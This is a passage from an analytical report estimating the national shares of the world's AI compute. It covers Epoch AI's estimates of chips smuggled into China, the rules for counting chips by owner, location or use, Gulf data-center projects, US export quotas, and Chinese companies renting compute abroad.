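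In these figures, chips that OpenAI or a Chinese company rents count as the cloud company's. This follows the ownership rule, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's heaviest users of compute, therefore own almost none of it. Hyperscalers also rent chips. Microsoft, for example, rents them from smaller cloud companies and provides them to its own customers, so the hyperscalers control somewhat more compute than they own.

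Epoch AI assigns ownership of jointly financed data centers without strict legal or financial criteria. It attributes all of Colossus 2 to xAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that runs it, although outside investors own part of it. Meta's planned Hyperion data center will require the same choice. The choice does not affect a US–China comparison when all the partners are American, but it would if a foreign fund owned half of a data center, as could happen at some of the sites planned in the Gulf.

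Epoch AI's "China" category also departs from a strict ownership rule, because it counts chips sold to customers in mainland China and does not trace buyers elsewhere to their ultimate parents. If a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary bought chips for a data center in Malaysia, an ownership rule would count them as Chinese, but Epoch would most likely put them in "Other". Epoch has not been able to fully break down the owners of about a quarter of all Nvidia compute.

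### How much smuggled compute is in China

The ownership figure of just over 5 percent leaves out chips that reached China in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for these chips through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's compute and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of the compute in China. Epoch now lists these chips in a separate owner category from official Chinese customers.

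Epoch based the figure on two estimates of the same quantity. The *diversion* estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 280,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate channels. Epoch lowers this number to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and raises it to account for undiscovered cases. The *resale* estimate starts from reporting in China, where reporters have counted sellers of restricted chips and asked how many they sell.

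Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of the alleged volume. The prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro involves 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose owners C4ADS could not determine, involves 111,000. In a rough calculation, counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the rest leaves about 190,000. If 80 percent of the reporting is accurate, that becomes 150,000. If the known cases are a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 600,000. Epoch's full simulation, which draws each of these inputs at random thousands of times, has a median of 530,000.

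The estimate depends almost entirely on the last step. Epoch's central assumption of 25 percent detection is based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. With 10 percent detection, the 150,000 would become 1.5 million, and with 80 percent it would become less than 200,000.

To estimate resales, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then adds a small allowance for chips that buyers obtain outside the market, which gives a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

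Epoch combines the two estimates by averaging their random draws, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The resulting range starts at 290,000, higher than the low end of either estimate alone. Averaging narrows a range in this way when the errors are independent, but these errors are only partly independent, because some cases appear in both sets of evidence and much of each set comes from journalists' reports. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

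Agreement with other estimates is only mildly reassuring for the same reason. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch took parts of its resale model from that work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but it also started from the CNAS figure. ChinaTalk reports that news of a single indictment, in the Supermicro case, raised its median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000.

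Counts of smuggled chips are easy to confuse with counts of H100-equivalents. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Epoch's median estimate is similar, at 466,000 chips. That equals 660,000 H100-equivalents because many of the chips are newer models, each with about two and a half times the computing power of an H100.

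The evidence has shifted in both directions since Epoch published its estimate in April 2026. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips when it audited the company in late 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them and that Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Taking Megaspeed out of the rough calculation above lowers the total from 600,000 to about 430,000. But Grunewald also cites a press report that a network moved about 240,000 restricted chips into China, some of which may be the same chips.

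SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, excluding the models Nvidia designed for that market. Epoch's data on American data centers implies roughly 680 to 860 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.0 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The SemiAnalysis total dates from November 2026 and presumably includes most of a year that Epoch's does not, so the two are compatible. However, outsiders can't check the proprietary model that produced the SemiAnalysis total.

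Very little of this volume appears directly in public records. C4ADS searched six months of Chinese procurement documents and found 56 restricted chips. It also searched trade data and found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. The investigators say their findings almost certainly understate the flow, but the gap between these findings and estimates of hundreds of thousands of chips shows how much every estimate relies on extrapolation.

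### Reconciling 10 percent with 5 percent

The three sets of compute shares differ in what they measure and when they end. The American ownership figure below covers the five hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave, a large cloud company. It is a minimum because it leaves out smaller American owners.

| Method | United States | China | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and production data | 72% | About 10% | Since 2022, published October 2026 |
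| Known clusters | About 75% | 15% | May 2025 |
| Ownership estimates | At least 77% | Just over 5% | End of 2025 |

The hyperscalers' 71 percent and the customs figure of 72 percent are close only by coincidence, because the first covers five companies' chips anywhere in the world and the second covers everyone's chips inside the United States. The better comparison is between the 77 percent owned by American companies and the 72 percent located in the United States. One would expect the owned share to be higher, since American companies own data centers abroad.

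The customs figure for China is about twice the ownership figure, which could be due to differences in counting rule, coverage or time period, or to smuggled chips.

Whether chips are counted by location or by owner explains almost none of the gap between China's two shares. Most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China, and Epoch identifies Chinese owners by sales to the mainland, so the two methods give nearly the same result for China. Both figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. If Chinese companies own chips abroad, a strict ownership rule would make China's ownership share higher than its location share, but the location share is the higher of the two. Only foreign-owned chips inside China could make the location share higher, and nothing suggests that there are many.

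Coverage explains about one percentage point. ChinaTalk's breakdown makes it possible to calculate this. It puts China's licensed purchases from Nvidia and AMD at about 460,000 H100-equivalents and Huawei's chips at about 700,000, which are the sources that Epoch's ownership data includes. Chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese designers add about 204,000. Using ChinaTalk's round figure of 20 million for the world, the shares at the end of 2025 build up as follows:

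| What counts as Chinese | H100-equivalents | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports and Huawei | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Plus other Chinese designers | 1.36 million | 6.8% |
| Plus smuggled chips, low estimate (290,000) | 1.65 million | 8.2% |
| Plus smuggled chips, **median (660,000)** | 2.02 million | **10.0%** |
| Plus smuggled chips, high estimate (1.6 million) | 2.96 million | 14.7% |

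The other Chinese designers' chips also raise the world total, to 20.2 million. The smuggled chips do not, because they were already counted elsewhere as Nvidia sales. On these numbers, smuggling accounts for a little over three of the roughly four percentage points between 5.8 and 10 percent, and including the other Chinese designers accounts for the rest.

The data are not precise enough to support so close a match. Epoch says 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world total, which implies a total closer to 22 million and would make the final share 9 percent. The calculation also stops at the end of 2025, and the customs figure was published ten months later.

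The later date probably makes the gap harder to explain. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* put growth in the world's AI compute at about 3.3-fold a year, and Epoch's more recent figure for chip sales is about 2.5-fold. At those rates, the 20 million of December 2025 would have grown to 40 to 50 million by the end of September 2026. The compute that existed when the ownership estimate was made would then be half of the total or less, so China's share depends mainly on how much of the new compute it obtained.

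China obtained little compute through legal channels. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since Washington began to allow those sales in December 2025. Even if licensed imports and Chinese production had given China 5 percent of the world's new compute, a generous assumption, its overall share without smuggled chips would have fallen from 6.8 percent to just under 6 percent.

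To reach 10 percent by then, China would have needed 1.7 to 2.1 million H100-equivalents from other sources. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 were smuggled through 2025. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026, which would buy about 620,000 more at the prices in the Supermicro case. Together these bring China to between 8 and 9 percent. The remaining one to two percentage points are well within the error of the inputs, and "about 10 percent" is itself rounded.

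The starting dates have little effect on China's share. Chinese companies bought A100 chips equivalent to about 62,000 H100s between 2020 and the first export controls in late 2022. Leaving them all out would lower China's share at the end of 2025 by 0.3 percentage points.

All of this assumes that the customs figure includes smuggled chips. It may include many of them, because Chinese customs can record servers that were exported in violation of US law, and the Malaysian trade figures suggest that it does. If the 10 percent figure excludes them, the agreement above is a coincidence. China would then have considerably more domestic or licensed compute than the ownership data shows, and adding the smuggled chips would raise its share above 10 percent.

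A Chinese government figure provides only a loose check on these counts, because it is unclear whether it refers to 16-bit or 8-bit operations. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, or 8 percent of the world total, which is between the counts with and without smuggled chips. If it refers to 8-bit operations, it equals half as many H100s, which is below even the total for licensed and Huawei chips.

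These choices affect the gap between the two countries more than they affect the American figure. If the Chinese total includes only licensed imports and Huawei chips, American companies own about 13 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Adding chips from other Chinese designers and the median estimate of smuggled chips reduces this to less than 8 times, without changing the American total. The extra chips are taken from the "Other" category, because Epoch assumes that none of the sales it credits to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI ended up in China.

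### What public data leaves open

The largest unknown is the share of chip smuggling that investigators have detected. More indictments would reveal more cases, but not how many remain undetected. Tavenner says devices that report a chip's location are attracting interest among American policymakers. If governments required them, these devices would resolve the uncertainty for new chips, but they would not help count the chips already in China or identify a chip's owner.

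The estimates also don't show how many of the chips work. Nvidia does not service smuggled hardware, and ChinaTalk's author considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair it. None of the national totals subtracts chips that have worn out. Sales-based figures also count chips before they are in use, because Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to a server manufacturer, and the finished machine may not be running until weeks or months later. When the world's stock more than doubles in a year, a three-month delay can mean that a fifth of the chips counted are not yet running.

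Counting chips in H100-equivalents favors the United States, though nobody has established by how much. The unit reflects peak arithmetic speed, so the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as only 224,000. But the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk calls it arguably better than an H100 at answering users' requests. Counting each H20 as a full H100 would more than double China's total of legally bought and Huawei chips. In a world comparison, that would overstate China's position, because newer American-owned chips also have faster memory and their count would rise too. Huawei's chips may also deliver less than their rated speed in practice, which would make China's current total too high.

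No public source gives both the owner and the location of most chips. Hyperscalers do not publish how many chips they keep in each country, so an analyst has to estimate the amount of American-owned compute outside the United States by adding up individual data centers.

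## American companies' data centers abroad and in the Gulf

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American hyperscalers commonly build data centers abroad, so some of the compute outside the United States belongs to American companies. How much of it a comparison should count as American depends on which party to a data center is used to assign its compute to a country.

### The parties to one data center

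At least seven parties can have a stake in one data center. The *host state* governs the territory, taxes the site and regulates its electricity. The *landowner* sells or leases the land. The *chip owner* paid for the processors, the *operator* runs them and decides who can log in, and the *user* trains or runs models on them. The *chip designer*, usually Nvidia, supplies the chips and the software that makes them useful. The *licensing government*, which for advanced chips is the United States, decides whether anyone may ship the chips to the site.

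The location rule assigns a data center to the country that hosts it, the ownership rule to the chip owner's country, and the use rule to the user's country. Under the origin rule, if applied to the chip designer, nearly every AI data center outside China counts as American. No rule directly assigns a data center to its operator's country. The headquarters rule comes closest, but only when the operator also owns the chips.

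*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI supply-chain companies are headquartered with where production and operations take place. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the chain, but only one is located in the country. Companies based in Vietnam are linked to one position, while the country hosts four.

### Three levels of compute sovereignty

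In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty", 2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examine how much AI compute is on each country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of those that supply the chips.

The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a method that uses cloud providers' websites and customer interfaces to record which types of AI chip are available in each *cloud region*, a cluster of large, interconnected data centers. The sample is nine public cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe.

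ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were spread across 33 countries. The chips were suitable for training models in 24 of these countries, and only for running them in the other nine. The Decoder gives the split by provider.

| Regions with AI chips | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
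| By territory (EU countries for Europe) | 26 (20%) | 22 (17%) | 27 (20%) | 57 (43%) |
| By provider's nationality | **87 (66%)** | **39 (30%)** | 6 (5%) | 0 |

The United States has four more regions than China by territory and 48 more by provider. Only 26 of the regions are in the United States, so at least 61 of the American providers' 87 regions must be abroad. At least 17 of the Chinese providers' 39 regions must also be outside China.

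At the third level, which concerns chips, US chipmakers supply more than 95 percent of the world's AI accelerators, and only the United States and China have domestic suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which summarises the research.

The census shows where a customer can rent AI chips and from whom, but it measures national compute poorly. It records which types of chip a region offers but not how many, so a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with 100,000. The United States has 20 percent of the census's regions but 72 percent of the compute in Epoch AI's customs data. The census also leaves out private clusters, such as those Meta builds for its own use.

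Weighting sites by investment gives a better idea of their size. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operate 18 percent of the projects, which account for 48 percent of the total value. Among projects reported to involve AI, the shares are 27 percent and 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies account for 5 percent of the total value, although projects in China are under-represented because little information about them is public.

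The American share could be considerably higher, because 36 percent of the value has no identified operator. American companies account for 75 percent of the value with a known operator. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects were announced.

### American cloud brands run by Chinese companies

Both studies need a rule for classifying American-branded cloud regions in China. Foreign companies cannot easily get the licences needed to run a public cloud there, so Amazon and Microsoft work through local partners. Sinnet runs Amazon's Beijing region, NWCD runs Amazon's Ningxia region, and 21Vianet runs Microsoft's Azure cloud in China. The Chinese partners sign the contracts with customers, while the American companies provide the technology and the brand. In 2017 Sinnet bought some of the physical equipment in the Beijing region from Amazon.

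These regions are located in China and run by Chinese operators, and only their technology is American in origin. Richardson and colleagues list 21Vianet as a Chinese operator, which fits their question of which country's courts can give the operator orders. A census based on the name on the website would count the same regions as American.

If five of the 87 American regions were of this kind, for example, counting them as Chinese would cut the American lead by provider from 48 regions to 38. The effect on compute is probably much smaller, because exporters need a US licence to send advanced chips to China, regardless of which company's brand the data center carries.

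### Three projects in the Gulf

Amazon's new cloud region in Saudi Arabia is an ordinary American cloud region located in the Gulf. Amazon announced it in March 2024 and plans to invest $5.3 billion in three groups of data centers and open the region in December 2026, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026).

Stargate UAE is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, and its American partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Under the plan announced in May 2025, G42 builds the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

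Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, is Saudi under the ownership rule, though reports differ on its owners. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) says that the kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns it, while Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that the state oil company Aramco has a 49 percent stake.

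| Party | Amazon's Saudi region | Stargate UAE | Humain's 84 MW expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Saudi Arabia | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
| Landowner | **Unclear** | Probably Emirati | Probably Saudi |
| Chip owner | Amazon | **Unclear**: G42 or its American partners | Apparently Humain |
| Operator | Amazon | OpenAI and Oracle | Apparently Humain |
| User | Amazon's customers in any country | OpenAI, and Emirati agencies and companies | An unnamed US customer (50 MW) and others (34 MW) |
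| Chip designer | American | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Licensing government | United States | United States | United States |

Only Amazon's region is clearly American-owned. Humain, a Saudi company, owns the capacity in its expansion, but an American customer is due to get 60 percent of it. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the expansion at about 27,000 chips, so the American customer would get roughly 16,000. Those 16,000 chips count as Saudi under the ownership rule and as American under the use rule.

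In May 2025, the press reported a preliminary agreement that would have allowed the Emirates to import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and 400,000 to American companies building data centers there. A count by ownership would assign 80 percent of these chips to the United States, while a count by location would assign all of them to the Emirates. The figures are limits on imports, so they do not show how many chips were delivered.

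### Capacity running, under construction and planned

Most published figures for the Gulf describe machines that do not exist yet.

| Project | Running | Under construction or on order | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Saudi region | Opening due December 2026 | Three groups of data centers | No figure in megawatts |
| UAE–US campus | **None confirmed** by mid-November 2026 | 1 GW, with the first 200 MW due in 2026 | 5 GW |
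| Humain | **Unclear** | 84 MW of Nvidia chips and the first 100 MW at Oxagon | 1.9 GW by 2030, over 6 GW later |

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026 from early on. On 17 November they were still "supposed to be live this year", according to IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026). Even if they start on time, they will be 4 percent of the 5 gigawatts reported in headlines.

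Humain's projects are at very different stages. Humain and its partner DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). In October a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh was still out to tender (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). The first chips for the 84-megawatt expansion are due in the last quarter of 2026, with more in 2027.

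Humain signed two loans on 8 November. One, for up to $293 million, finances chips for about 25 megawatts of computing. The other, for up to $373 million, finances substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies interprets the loans as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. An analyst who counted the second loan as 1 gigawatt of computing would overstate the capacity of the chips financed by a factor of 40.

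Humain's longer-term figures are at least consistent with each other. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Nvidia was to supply Humain with up to 600,000 chips. The October expansion implies about 320 chips per megawatt. At that ratio, 600,000 chips would need about 1.9 gigawatts, Humain's target for 2030.

### The war with Iran

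The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to the World Economic Forum (2026).

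None of this noticeably changed the count of AI chips, because the Amazon and Oracle sites were not AI data centers, as Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) points out. The larger effect is on plans for data centers. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the site. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war.

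Emirati officials are now revising the 5-gigawatt project. Reuters' sources, cited by The Straits Times, expect the first gigawatt to continue with added protection and the rest to be spread across the country, partly underground. G42 says work is progressing as planned. If the project is dispersed, a database of individual sites will have to list several medium-sized data centers instead of one campus, although the planned total may stay the same.

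Analysts disagree about how much of its planned data-center capacity the Gulf will lose because of the war. The World Economic Forum thinks the war could cause a lasting slowdown and lead investors to demand higher returns for risk. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that Iran tried to scare off investors and failed. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain considers itself on schedule and plans to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. So far the projects have mostly continued, which supports the Middle East Institute's view. But companies seldom abandon a site halfway through construction, so whether the later phases go ahead will be better evidence.

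### How a ranking put the Emirates second in the world

A 2025 ranking published on Voronoi, a data graphics site, placed the United Arab Emirates second in the world in AI compute and Saudi Arabia third. The last column below shows each country's compute per chip.

| Country | H100-equivalents | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.6 million | 5.7 million | 7 |
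| United Arab Emirates | Over 23 million | 188,000 | **122** |
| Saudi Arabia | Over 7 million | 54,000 | **130** |
| China | 400,000 | 628,000 | 0.6 |

These cannot be machines that were running in 2025. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, fewer than the ranking lists for the Emirates alone. No chip is 122 times as fast as an H100, either. The Blackwell chips then on sale were about two and a half times as fast, so 188,000 of them would equal about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

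The ranking probably counted planned sites together with existing ones. Developers often announce a site's power or performance before they say how many chips it will hold, so planned sites can raise the compute column without raising the chip column. Construction of the Emirates' largest project had barely begun in 2025.

Planned sites may not explain the whole figure. American data centers hold 680 to 860 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that density, the full 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would hold 3.4 to 4.3 million, less than a fifth of the 23 million. The rest must come from an assumption of much faster future chips, other large plans or an error in the ranking.

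Counting plans also distorts the comparison with China, which discloses few of its plans. In the ranking, the Emirates have more than 50 times China's compute. Actual Chinese compute at the end of 2025 was about 1.2 to 2 million H100-equivalents, depending on which chips are included. A ranking of compute should include only sites that are running, and list planned capacity separately with its expected date.

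### The American share with capacity abroad included

In Epoch AI's customs data, about 18 percent of AI compute is outside the United States (72 percent) and China (about 10 percent). Let *L* be the share located in the United States, *A* the American-owned share abroad and *F* the foreign-owned share inside the United States. The share that American companies own is

$$O = L + A - F$$

Large American companies own at least 77 percent of the world's compute, so *A* must be at least 5 percentage points, and higher if foreigners own chips in the United States. This minimum is rough because the figures come from different datasets and dates.

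Richardson and colleagues' investment shares give a higher estimate. American companies account for 56 percent of the AI investment in that dataset, and 75 percent of the investment with a known operator. If they run the same share of the compute in third countries, 10 or 13.5 of the 18 percentage points are American, respectively. The table assumes that no foreign company owns chips in the United States, and keeps China at 10 percent.

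| What counts as American | American share | Lead over China | Ratio to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the United States | 72% | 62 points | 7.2 |
| Plus the minimum owned abroad | 77% | 67 points | 7.7 |
| Plus 56% of third countries' compute | **82%** | 72 points | 8.2 |
| Plus 75% of third countries' compute | 86% | 76 points | 8.6 |
| Plus all of third countries' compute | 90% | 80 points | 9.0 |

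The most plausible range for the American share is 77 to 86 percent. The upper end is less certain because the investment data cover operators instead of owners and include projects that may never open. Either way, the American share rises, third countries' share falls, and China's stays the same.

Assigning compute by who uses it would also add to the US total the compute that American companies use but foreign companies own. No worldwide figures exist for this compute, but the Gulf examples are small. With the same computing power per megawatt as American data centers, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold about 136,000 to 172,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.3 to 0.4 percent of the 40 to 50 million that the world probably had by the end of September 2026. Humain's 50 megawatts for an American customer would add about 0.1 percent. Even if neither is American-owned, counting both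 as American would raise the US share by about half a percentage point at most.

The full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would be 1.4 to 2.2 percent of the same total, and a smaller share by the time it opens because the world's stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI's Josh You doubts that the Gulf was ever going to host more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centers, since its economies produce only about 2 percent of world GDP and electricity costs more in the Emirates than in the United States.

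These additions can only raise the American share. A full use rule would also subtract the American compute that European, Japanese or Gulf customers rent, since many of the clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* are available remotely. The American share could then be lower than under the location rule.

### Whether American ownership means American control

Counting foreign data centers as American makes most sense if the United States controls them. International law gives a state jurisdiction over what happens on its soil (the *territorial principle*) and over its citizens and companies even when they act abroad (the *nationality principle*). An American company's data center in Riyadh therefore falls under both Saudi and American jurisdiction.

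The argument for American control begins with the company that operates the data center. Amazon has to obey American law wherever it does business, including laws that compel American companies to hand over data stored abroad. An operator can also keep records of who rents its chips, check what customers say about their use, and cut off customers that the government has banned. Richardson and colleagues see this oversight as a complement to export controls because it applies to chips that have already left the country.

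The US government also has leverage because the host country will want more chips. AI hardware becomes outdated quickly, and a government that seized a data center could expect no export licences for the next generation of chips and no help from Nvidia with repairs. This leverage has already worked at least once, when the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for access to American technology.

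The argument for assigning a data center's computing power to the host country rests on the host's physical control of the building. Police can enter it, the utility can cut its power, and the government can tax its income or order a sale. The American company has no comparable way to retrieve its chips. The host can also gain control by milder means than seizure. Many governments now demand full operational control of clouds on their territory, and sometimes majority local ownership, according to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*. The European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act aims to keep non-European providers from running infrastructure for sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press. China's rules go as far as putting a Chinese operator in charge of foreign companies' clouds.

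American companies have responded with "sovereign" services that promise host countries more control. Stanford HAI surveyed such services from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they increase domestic control over equipment and data, but often change how customers depend on the supplier without ending that dependence. For example, a French hospital may keep its records in France and still rely on an American company for updates.

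Neither argument establishes full control. Richardson and colleagues themselves stress that a legal claim becomes control only if the government can enforce it, the company cooperates and international agreements allow it. In ordinary times the American operator decides who gets access, so counting chips by owner better shows who can rent them. Counting by location better shows what each side would keep in a serious dispute, because the host country has the machines and Washington can only withhold future chips.

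The war added a risk that neither government controls. Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf, which is within its range, and cited American support for the region's AI industry as its reason, according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry*. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* warns that the United States takes on this kind of dependence whenever it relies on infrastructure abroad. An analyst estimating how much compute the United States could count on in a war should therefore give a megawatt in Abu Dhabi less weight than one in Texas.

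### The quotas of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to limit this dependence by law. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let large American cloud companies ship advanced chips to most of the world under a general authorisation, without a licence for each shipment. In return, a company had to meet three quotas:

1. At least 50 percent of its AI computing power had to stay in the United States.
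2. No more than 25 percent could be outside the United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany.
3. No more than 7 percent could be in any single country outside that group.

The quotas combined two of the six rules. They used a company's headquarters to decide whether it was American, then restricted where its chips could be located. They did little about remote use. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the rule, the researcher Lennart Heim notes that a customer does not need AI chips on its own premises because it can connect to a data center anywhere.

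Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026, the administration introduced a licence exemption for American companies in five countries, with monthly reports instead of quotas.

The first two quotas would probably not have constrained American companies as a group. Even if these companies owned every chip outside the United States and China, those chips would make up 20 percent of their compute (18 of 90 percentage points), which is below both limits. Individual companies could still have exceeded the limits.

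The third limit would have been a serious obstacle in the Gulf, because neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia was among the 18 allies. A company that owned all the chips in Stargate UAE's first gigawatt would have needed 10 to 12 million H100-equivalents worldwide to stay under 7 percent. Google, the largest owner, had about 5 million at the end of 2025. Several American companies could have divided the site, each with its own 7 percent limit, but chips owned by G42 would have faced separate, much tighter limits for local buyers.

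## Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad

Some of the AI chips in Malaysia, Japan and Norway belong to American, Singaporean, Japanese or British companies but run models for Chinese companies. Both the ownership rule and the location rule leave these chips out of China's total. The use rule includes them, which on current estimates raises China's share of the world's compute from about 9 percent to between 12 and 14 percent.

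### How a rental works

A non-Chinese cloud company buys the chips and runs them in a data center outside China. A Chinese developer leases some or all of the capacity, and its engineers use it remotely. Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest language models this way in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to TechSpot, which cites the *Financial Times*. They have moved more of this work abroad since April 2025, when the US government tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20 chip.

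Chinese customers have reserved much of the new computing capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). AI chips lose much of their value in that time as faster ones appear. A customer with a seven-year contract therefore gets most of the chips' useful work, although counts based on ownership assign the chips to the owner's country.

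The rules classify four arrangements differently:

| Arrangement | Ownership rule | Location rule | Use rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a foreign cloud, such as a Japanese one in Japan | Japan | Japan | **China** |
| Renting from an American cloud in a third country, such as Oracle in Malaysia | United States | Malaysia | **China** |
| Renting from an American cloud inside the United States | United States | United States | **China** |
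| A Chinese company's own data center abroad | **China** | Host country | Depends on the customers |

Almost all the evidence concerns rentals in third countries. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably also rent chips inside the United States, which is legal, but most likely prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

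A Chinese company that builds its own data center abroad has a harder time getting chips because it needs a US licence to buy them. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* confirms that this requirement applies to the company's subsidiaries everywhere. Its data centers abroad therefore probably hold mostly older, slower or Chinese-made chips, unless a foreign partner owns the equipment.

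### The documented rentals

The table converts each Blackwell chip, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, B300 and GB300, into two and a half H100-equivalents.

| Chinese company | Provider and site | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle, Malaysia | Perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents **when complete** | 625,000 |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | 90,000 |
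| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 |
| INF Tech | A data center in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | 5,750 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | Over 5,000 |

The Oracle cluster is the largest entry and the least certain. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer, and the 250,000 figure is a projection for their biggest joint cluster in Southeast Asia, presumably the one in Johor. The other five rentals add up to about 153,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what the Oracle cluster would hold, so any estimate of the total depends heavily on how much of that cluster is running.

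Aolani, founded in Singapore, is a *neocloud*, a newer cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips. It had committed to about 80 megawatts in Malaysia in 2026. In October it signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts, due to start operating in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). At the density of American data centers, those 500 megawatts would hold 340,000 to 430,000 H100-equivalents. They should not be included in a current count of Chinese compute, because they are only planned and Aolani says it will also serve global hyperscalers and local customers.

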